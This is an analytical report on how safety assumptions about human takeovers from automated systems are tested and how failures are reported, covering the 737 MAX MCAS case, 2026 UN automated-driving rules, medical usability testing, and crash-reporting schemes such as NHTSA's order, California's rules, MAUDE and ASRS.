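A larger sample does not help if the test leaves out what makes the task difficult. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019 are a clear example. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing judged that pilots could handle the failure involved.

The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by adjusting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS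 would act again five seconds later.

The pilots were thus the fallback for a false sensor reading. Boeing made four assumptions about them, which were consistent with federal rules and guidance:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
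- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing checked its assessment in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It reasoned that the test concerned the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause. On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements.

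The simulator test didn't include the faulty sensor, so it also left out the sensor's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the alerts that the NTSB describes identified MCAS. The crews had to find the right procedure while several warnings pointed to other problems.

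Three crews faced this failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the flight before the first crash, pilots in the same aircraft countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric control of the stabiliser. He switched it on again, found that the problem returned, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew that crashed the next day countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash apparently used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The electric control seems to have been on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose once more.

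The crew who landed safely showed that recovery was possible, but that is not enough to support the assumption that trained pilots would recover promptly. The NTSB's chairman said that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was a task for the authorities investigating each accident. The report criticised the certification process, which let a manufacturer assume that pilots would respond correctly without testing their response to all the alerts that would accompany the failure.

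In 2002, a joint study by the US aviation regulator and the industry had already found that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the regulator develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. It also asked for standards for diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action, and compared the two accidents with Air France 447. After that crash, the BEA had proposed a dedicated warning. The file on that proposal closed in February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

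Carmakers and hospitals can cheaply test handovers with all the warnings a real failure would produce. To test a handover caused by an iced-over camera, a carmaker should block the camera and let every resulting warning appear, rather than play only the takeover tone. A hospital rehearsing a robot failure should include the error messages, the frozen picture and the patient monitor's alarms. Participants should not know which failure is coming.

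### What the 2026 UN rules require

Two parallel sets of UN rules from June 2026 set out how carmakers must prove that an automated system is safe. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that each country decides how to use. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for it, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

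A country that voted for the template does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin its own process for incorporating some or all of the text, and must give written notice if it decides it can't.

Both texts ask the manufacturer for three kinds of evidence before release.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | What it could reveal about a handover |
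|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for managing safety from design to retirement | Who checks assumptions about drivers, and what happens when one proves wrong |
| Safety case | Claims about safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence | Why the manufacturer believes that drivers will respond, or that the car is safe if they don't |
| Tests | Results from computer simulation, test tracks and real roads | Whether the request, the waiting period and the fallback work |

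Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to a session record published with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". UN Regulation 157 is more specific on this point, with its ten-second minimum.

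The rules are flexible because they have to cover both a motorway system with a driver and a taxi without one, and because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The manufacturer also has to show that its test methods are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Amendments proposed just before the vote, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require it to document what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are.

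A safety case can contain the same mistake as Boeing's analysis. A manufacturer might claim that drivers will take over within ten seconds because the alert is loud and clear, and support this with a simulator test in which nothing else was happening. An assessor with no fixed test to apply has to notice that this evidence is inadequate. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every assumption about human behaviour, with the test that supports it, the number of participants and the number who failed.

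Some details an assessor would need are still unsettled. The guidance on interpreting the rules is a draft that governments may adopt in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

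Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC point out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. One manufacturer could start timing at an early notice and another at the urgent request, so their takeover times and time budgets would not be comparable. The group proposes that an early notice should not count as the start. It also wants warnings that use at least two senses and grow stronger if the driver doesn't respond, a gradual reduction in the car's control, and a safe stop if the driver is not suitably engaged when the time runs out.

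These proposals would turn good practice into things an assessor can check. The working group that will consider them holds its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so manufacturers will probably gain approvals under the current wording before it changes.

### The case for a shared test battery

Regulators could fill part of this gap with a fixed set of handover tests that every manufacturer runs in the same way. A set for Level 3 cars might contain five scenarios.

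| Scenario | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The motorway ends in two kilometres | A planned handover with an early notice |
| A lane is closed ahead in dense traffic | A sudden request that needs a decision |
| A sensor fails in a bend, with nothing unusual to see | A request that the driver may not believe |
| A real request follows several unnecessary ones | The effect of false alarms |
| The driver never responds | The car's ability to stop safely alone |

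The battery would specify the participants as well as the scenarios. The participants would be ordinary drivers, including older people, new drivers and people with hearing loss, each busy with something the system permits. Manufacturers would use the same measures and publish the number of failures in every scenario, along with the highest failure rate consistent with that number.

Shared tests would mainly help buyers, insurers and regulators compare systems. At present, a manufacturer can choose an easy scenario, test its own young employees and report an average. Shared tests would also make research easier to combine, since results for a new alert or time budget would be on the same scale as earlier ones.

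Manufacturers might design to the test, making their cars excellent in the five scenarios and no better elsewhere. Organisers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by changing details each time, such as the shape of the bend or the position of the closed lane, and by keeping some scenarios secret until the day. The tests would probably have missed Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes if nobody had thought to include such lanes. Passing them should therefore be a minimum requirement, with the safety case covering everything else.

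A single score is open to the reasonable objection that systems operate in different conditions. A system that works only in traffic jams should not have to pass a test at 130 km/h, and its easier task might make it look better than a faster system. Testers could instead run each system through every relevant scenario at that system's maximum speed and print the speed beside the result. Insulin pumps need different scenarios from cars, but results for both can show failures to respond separately from the average.

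Testing with volunteers would cost about €600,000 if each session cost €500, which is a guess. Four of the scenarios need volunteers, and 300 people in each would make 1,200 sessions. BMW would charge the same amount for its €6,000 Level 3 option on 100 cars. A large carmaker could afford this, but it would be a burden for a small one. The volunteers would need to return after a software update only if it changed the request to take over, the time allowed or the way the car monitors its driver.

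Published figures could also mislead. If one system has no failures in 300 trials and another has two, their highest plausible failure rates are 1.0% and 2.1%, but that difference could easily be luck. Ranking systems on these figures would reward lucky manufacturers. Regulators should instead publish the ranges and set a threshold that every system must meet.

On balance, the case for a test battery is strong, provided that passing it does not guarantee approval. The UN working group's mandate calls for performance-based, technology-neutral requirements, and a test that counts failed handovers meets both conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN session in January that the country's corresponding national rules would go beyond the shared text by adding more detailed provisions.

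### Lessons from medical usability tests

Medical-device makers already test whether ordinary users can operate a product safely. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that a manufacturer first identify the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. Restoring insulin delivery after a blocked tube would be one. The manufacturer tests early designs to find problems, then runs a final validation test on the finished device.

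The test should represent the people who will use the device and the places where they will use it. RegDesk, which covers medical-device regulation, reports a minimum of 15 participants for each distinct group of users. A test of a device used by nurses, patients and parents might therefore need at least 15 people from each group.

Fifteen people are far too few to establish a low failure rate, since a test with no failures is consistent with a true rate of 18%. They are enough to find common problems, though, because a flaw that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once. The FDA accepts that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, so it gives more weight to the severity of the harm. Under that approach, one participant who gives a double dose of insulin is a reason to examine the design, even if the other 14 do everything correctly.

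Carmakers could adopt this attitude to individual failures. If one driver in 300 turns the wheel the wrong way in a simulator, the cause may be a confusing display that the manufacturer can fix, so even a single error is worth investigating. Carmakers could also copy the FDA's preference for changing the design over adding warnings or training, which depend on the user having the manual or remembering the lesson. A similar proposal from Dutch researchers, *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S* (de Goede, Jansen and van Grondelle, 2022), sets out a route towards auditing how manufacturers design for users before a vehicle is approved.

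Medical-device makers could pay attention to response time, as carmakers do. A usability test that records only whether a parent eventually restores the insulin does not show how long the parent slept through the alert. Tests of devices that hand control back should time the response from the alert, include some alerts at night, and use far more than 15 people for the few tasks where a slow response could kill.

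Regulators should also assess the handover separately from the interface. Guidance announced in May helps manufacturers decide what usability evidence to submit (FDA, 2026). According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the factors include how long people have used the interface, how complex it is and whether existing safeguards are adequate. An insulin pump could keep its familiar screens while a new algorithm took over more of the dosing. The interface would look low-risk, but a test of the old version would not show whether people could take back the larger share of dosing if the algorithm failed.

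Aircraft makers have the simulators and professional users that the other industries lack. They could adopt medicine's habit of testing with representative users before accepting that a task is easy. For example, they could have tested 15 airline pilots on a failed angle-of-attack sensor, with all the resulting alerts and no advance warning. That would have been too few pilots to measure the risk of an MCAS failure. But if one in five pilots responded too slowly, the test would have had a 96% chance of showing at least one slow response.

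## Reporting failures and sharing the data between companies

Tests with 15 pilots or 300 drivers find common problems. Rarer ones appear only after a system is in use, and a company may see each of them once or never. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake there and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots can confidentially report their own errors.

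### What each scheme collects

Road transport, medicine and aviation now have several reporting schemes, and they collect very different things.

| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | What the public sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Carmakers, suppliers and operators named in the order | A sufficiently serious crash with automation on in the previous 30 seconds | Individual reports, updated monthly, with up to three fields withheld | Near misses, failures without a crash, distance driven |
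| California's disengagement reports, now replaced | Companies testing automated cars | A test driver or the system ending automated driving because of a failure or for safety | Yearly lists of events and test miles | Cars in commercial service |
| California's 2026 replacement | Companies testing or operating automated cars | Collisions, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking | The reporting rules set no publication schedule | Interventions that the company does not class as system failures |
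| 2026 UN rules | Manufacturers | Safety problems found by monitoring cars in use | Nothing yet, because UN Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 | Whatever the manufacturer's monitoring overlooks |
| MAUDE, the US medical-device database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report; clinicians and patients may | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Individual reports without patients' names | Events that nobody reports, and the number of times people used the device |
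| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, voluntarily | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | Anonymous accounts in a searchable database | Events that nobody chooses to report |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets stricter reporting rules for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2. At all these levels, a company has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. At Level 3 and above, it must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and report many minor crashes monthly. For example, a company must report a crash in which a Level 3 car hits a barrier and needs towing, but it doesn't have to report the same crash in a Level 2 car if no one is killed or taken to hospital and no airbag deploys.

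The duty to report begins when the company hears of a crash, even from a news story it has not checked. A company that reports late or falsely can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order does not require companies to report failures without a crash, however serious they are. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety (2026) reported the incidents that led to the ban. By Waymo's account, none of them caused a collision, so the company had no duty to report them under the order. It also had no duty to report the incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin.

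NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a means of comparing companies. The agency considered widening the order to require mileage or near-miss reports but decided against it, because they would add to companies' work and it can request more information when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for finding defects that have already caused crashes, but less useful for finding handovers that go wrong many times before anyone is hurt.

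The United Nations rules could fill some of this gap because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they require a framework for monitoring and reporting after cars go on sale. But the reports will be hard to compare until governments define when a handover begins.

### Ten seconds before the crash

Suppose a car hands control to its driver, who steers too sharply and hits a barrier ten seconds later. Under the federal order, this counts as a crash involving automation because the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. A company that uses a five-second window would record it as a manual-driving crash.

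NHTSA chose a 30-second window to allow for handover time and mode confusion. For the same reason, it counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as "engaged". A five-second window is too short because it ends before drivers like those in Gruden's study have settled after a handover.

The choice of time window can change both crash counts in a comparison, because a crash no longer counted as automated may be counted as manual instead. A hypothetical fleet drives 100 million km with automation and 100 million km without. In 60 crashes, automation was on at impact or had ended within the previous five seconds. In another 25, it had ended between five and 30 seconds before impact. The other 175 happened in ordinary manual driving.

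| Window | Crashes counted as automated | Crashes counted as manual | Apparent benefit of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 60 | 200 | 70% fewer crashes |
| 30 seconds | 85 | 175 | 51% fewer crashes |

A longer window also includes some crashes that have nothing to do with the handover. If this fleet had a million handovers at 100 km/h, the cars would travel about 700,000 km in total between five and 30 seconds afterwards. At the ordinary crash rate for manual driving, only one or two of the 25 crashes would happen over that distance by chance. Handovers often happen in difficult places, so the number of unrelated crashes could be higher, but coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the 25.

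It would be better to publish the number of seconds between the end of automation and the impact. Anyone could then choose their own time window, and a company would gain nothing by picking a short one.

### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 system, are in dispute. Tesla's finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026) reports that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these figures in June 2026, after a Reuters investigation found that Tesla was exaggerating.

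The letter, published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), makes four criticisms of the method.

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with all American cars, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds.
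- It relied on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

Tesla has described its five-second rule as conservative because it counts crashes that happen within five seconds after the driver switches the system off. That fairly answers the objection that Tesla counts only crashes with the system on at impact. But the rule leaves out a crash that the car has made hard to avoid if the driver takes control seven seconds before impact. Tesla also acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damage to a car can affect what the company records.

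Comparing airbag crashes with towing crashes is probably the most serious of the four problems, because it makes FSD look safer even if the two groups of cars are equally safe. The effect of the window is harder to judge because outsiders do not know how many Tesla crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD ends. These problems mean that the published figures cannot support a claim as large as "10x", but they do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

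Tesla still has to use the 30-second window in its reports to NHTSA, but the public can't read those reports in full. The order lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. The senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly uses this option to hide details, and they ask why NHTSA lets it redact "all details". That phrase is an overstatement, because fields such as the type of road and the object hit remain public. But readers would need the written account to learn whether the car asked for help. In a 2025 court case over these records, Tesla argued that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software works.

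Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that in both crashes a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a live lane, and that Tesla redacted the reason. The cars might have stopped because their drivers ignored a request from the system, or because the software detected an obstacle that was not there. These faults need different remedies, and other manufacturers can't tell from the public record whether their own cars might have either. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further deaths in which federal records list Tesla's systems as engaged.

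### What disengagement counts measure

California required companies to report each year how often test drivers took control because of a failure or another safety concern, whether or not a crash followed. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the twelve months to November 2025.

People used the reports to rank companies, although the department says it did not design them for this. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have moved its testing to busier streets, tried out unfinished software or told its drivers to be more careful.

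The number of disengagements is a bad target because a company can lower it by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Suppose drivers step in ten times in 10,000 miles, and only one of those interventions prevents a crash. If the company tells them to wait until they are sure, they might step in three times. Its published figure would improve from 1,000 to 3,333 miles per disengagement, even though the software was no better and the testing was more dangerous.

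Companies could also interpret the rule differently. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off automated driving after a failure, or when safe operation required it. Companies had to judge whether safety required a particular intervention, and a cautious company would count more interventions as disengagements.

California dropped these reports in 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Test companies must now report each time a driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the system from driving reliably. This applies even if a simulation suggests nothing would have happened. Companies also report the miles each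 car drives itself, which makes it possible to calculate the rate of these takeovers per mile. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, according to California DMV (2026).

The new trigger removes many trivial events, but it may also remove some of the most important ones. In the Tempe crash, every component passed its self-check while the software repeatedly misjudged a pedestrian. If a test driver had braked in time, the company could have classified the braking as either a system failure or a precaution. The same ambiguity arises when a driver takes over from a car that is following the wrong lane marking with high confidence. Drivers who catch silent failures provide some of the best evidence that such failures exist, but the new rule lets the company decide whether to report that evidence.

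Under the California DMV rules, the new form requires the time, place and cause of each failure, but not whether the car requested a takeover or how quickly the driver responded. Some of the old reports included response times, which Favarò and colleagues used to calculate takeover times on real roads. The DMV can still demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, but researchers can't rely on receiving it.

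The trigger for hard-braking reports is better. The February proposal called for a report when a car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, with braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A company can measure this without deciding whether anyone was at fault. The same approach would suit takeovers. For example, a rule could require a report whenever a driver brakes that hard within 30 seconds of taking control.

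### Reports without a denominator

MAUDE has the opposite weakness from the disengagement reports, because it records harm and malfunctions but not how often people use each device. The number of reports depends on two things:

reports per 10,000 operations = failures per 10,000 operations × share of failures reported.

Suppose one surgical robot fails 10 times in 10,000 operations and hospitals report half of the failures, while another fails 20 times in the same number of operations and hospitals report a tenth. MAUDE would receive five reports about the first robot and two about the second, so the robot that fails more often would look safer. Even someone who knew the number of operations could not work out the true failure rates without knowing what share of failures hospitals reported.

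The share of failures that get reported can change over time, which may be why reports about surgical robots rose by 2013 while reported harm held steady. Several people may report the same event. Manufacturers can combine some similar malfunctions in a quarterly summary, so one entry may cover many events. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm. The FDA warns against using its MAUDE database to calculate or compare rates.

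The number of crash reports about automated vehicles depends partly on what companies must report and how they learn of crashes. NHTSA expects about 5,400 initial reports a year about Level 3 to 5 systems and 3,700 about Level 2, although Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and Waymo's fleet has only thousands. Companies must report more types of crashes for Levels 3 to 5, and those cars usually transmit more data. Many Level 2 manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one without them.

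MAUDE would also miss most medical handovers even if everyone followed the reporting rules. An insulin pump that leaves automatic mode because its sensor has expired is working as designed. If a parent sleeps through the alert and the child is unharmed, there may be nothing to report, even though the same events could seriously hurt another child.

### One record for cars and medical devices

In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard way to report adverse events involving surgical robots. They worry that as robots do more of an operation, the surgeon, staff, hospital and manufacturer share the work, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for a mistake. They also recommend that developers complete an assessment for each robot, and that "Robo-Terms" set out each party's duties in advance, much as standard trade terms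 settle whether a buyer or a seller is responsible for goods in transit.

Standard reports would give regulators better evidence, and an agreed list of duties would make the reports easier to write. But the proposal presents reporting partly as a way to manage responsibility. A nurse who expects a report to help decide who pays may leave out the most useful detail, such as having removed the wrong instrument first. It would be safer to separate collecting evidence from managing responsibility, and to record what each person and machine did without asking who was to blame.

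A handover record could use six fields in both transport and medicine. The example is an invented crash involving a Level 3 car.

| Field | What the company records | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why control changed, and who or what noticed the problem | Closed lane ahead, detected by the car |
| Warning given | Each signal and when it began | Tone and spoken message 14 seconds before impact |
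| Time allowed | Time from the request until the system would stop or could no longer continue | 10 seconds |
| Response | First deliberate input, when automation ended, and what the person did | First input after 3.4 seconds; automation ended after 4.0; sharp steering |
| Outcome | Any harm, damage or near miss, and the time since automation ended | Car hit a barrier 10 seconds after automation ended; towed, nobody hurt |
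| Exposure | Total use and number of handovers with the same software that month | 2.4 million km and 2,600 requests |

A five-second window would leave this crash out of the automated total. The full record shows that the driver responded in good time and still lost control, so a louder alarm would not have helped. This suggests that the car should have reduced its steering help gradually. The federal order would cover the crash, but the details of the warning and response might appear only in the written account, which the company can ask to withhold.

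For an insulin pump, the trigger might be an expired sensor at 3 a.m., and the response might be a parent waking 95 minutes later. The time allowed would be the period before the pump left automatic mode, and reporters would also note the preset dose that followed. Exposure would be the number of days in automatic mode and the number of exits from it. After a surgical robot fails, the time allowed may depend on how fast the patient is bleeding, so the team would have to estimate it and mark it as an estimate.

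Companies should complete the whole record after any harm, near miss or lack of response, and after silent failures, for which the warning field would read "none". Monthly totals would be enough for ordinary handovers, and readers would need them to calculate failure rates. For example, if 13 of the 2,600 drivers had failed to respond, the failure rate would be 0.5%.

### Secrets, lawsuits, gaming and cost

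Companies often object that such records would reveal trade secrets, which is the reason Waymo gave for withholding how often its remote staff help its cars. A rival could learn something from a sudden rise in failures after a software update, but the six fields do not describe how the software works. A regulator could replace the version name with a code that stays the same across reports, so readers could see whether an update made handovers worse without learning which product it was in. NHTSA already treats most crash details as public, because anyone can get similar information from police records.

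Fear of lawsuits is harder to address. A detailed account of a handover could help an injured person sue, so a company's lawyers may prefer a vague one. After a serious crash, the public interest in the facts outweighs the company's interest in avoiding a lawsuit, and a victim should not lose evidence because the company has sent it to a regulator. Confidentiality is much easier to justify for near misses, because nobody has a claim and the company could otherwise stay silent. US medical device rules let a manufacturer state that its report does not admit fault, a modest protection that other sectors could copy.

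A company could also manipulate the record, for example by programming a car to hand over just before a likely crash or by reporting a failed takeover as a planned one. Recording exact times would reveal last-moment handovers. Inspectors could detect mislabelled takeovers by comparing a random sample of records with the original sensor data. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and complaints, but it declined to require independent verification because that would delay reports. Checking a sample afterwards would avoid the delay. California's rules would make such checks possible, because they require test cars to keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and preserve it for three years.

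The time needed to fill in the forms looks manageable. NHTSA estimates two hours for each report and 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies, or roughly 175 hours each. A small firm with five crashes would need ten hours. According to NHTSA, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, questioned the estimates and asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days. NHTSA changed neither the estimates nor the deadline. Equipment that records a handover accurately would cost a small company more than the reporting. A car that can request a takeover must already track most of the necessary times, but an older medical device may not, so regulators could require the full record only for new models.

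### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1976. Many describe the reporter's own violation of a rule, which gave people good reason not to send them. When the FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year.

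Someone who makes a mistake sends an account to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before adding it to the database. NASA returns a slip that proves the person reported it. If the FAA later finds out about the violation by another route, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that they

- reported it within ten days,
- did not break the rule deliberately,
- were not involved in an accident or a crime, and
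- have had no other violation in the past five years.

The scheme works because a neutral body holds the reports, reporters get something they value, and they can see that it leads to warnings and published lessons. It does not excuse accidents, so it is no precedent for giving a carmaker immunity after a fatal crash. Its counts have the same limits as MAUDE's, since nobody knows how many pilots do not report.

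Operating theatres meet these conditions best. Surgeons and nurses have professional licences, understand what went wrong and may fear being sued. A US law from 2005 keeps many reports to approved patient safety organisations out of court. Anonymity is harder to protect, because colleagues could easily identify the team if only one hospital in a region performs a certain robotic operation.

Test drivers and remote assistants are also trained observers, but they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. A neutral body could accept their reports without telling the company who sent them. The employer might still recognise the event and identify the person who reported it, so they would also need legal protection against dismissal.

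The model doesn't suit ordinary car owners. Most have never heard of a takeover time, and the regulator has no penalty to waive when someone reacts slowly to an alert. Many would not remember what happened, like the drivers in Favarò's experiment who wrongly recalled braking. Automatic records would be more useful for cars and insulin pumps, along with a short question to the user about anything the machine cannot measure, such as whether they understood the request.

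### What companies already share

Several carmakers pool some safety data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which also includes NHTSA. They send details of their cars' equipment to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that also helps airlines share flight data. MITRE links these details to police crash records and publishes combined results without ranking the companies. The studies have covered tens of millions of cars and found that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the rear-end crashes in which the equipped car would have hit the one in front.

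Confidentiality persuaded competitors to take part, but it also prevents buyers from using the results to choose between them. The studies measure whether cars with a feature crash less often and do not record individual handovers. Adding the six fields would be a small step for companies that already trust MITRE with their data.

Another industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, publishes recommended practices instead of data. One of them lists what a driverless car should record to help investigators understand a crash. The list could make companies' records compatible, but it does not oblige any company to share them. In robotic surgery, the closest equivalent is still only a proposal by Ryan and colleagues that hospitals keep a record of emergency undockings.

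Airlines have an incentive to share data on failures because passengers who read about a crash may avoid flying altogether, which hurts every airline. Carmakers may lack this incentive. Tesla, for example, advertises its cars as safer than others, so it has little reason to volunteer figures that might contradict that claim. Voluntary sharing can help engineers find faults common to several companies, but only a legal duty to report is likely to produce figures that outsiders can compare.

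American law could move in that direction. Senator Edward Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January 2026, would make companies report the distance their automated cars travel and their unplanned stops, according to his office (2026). Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's work. The present order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency has asked for research on the 30-second window, so this is a good time to propose that companies report the exact interval between a handover and a crash.
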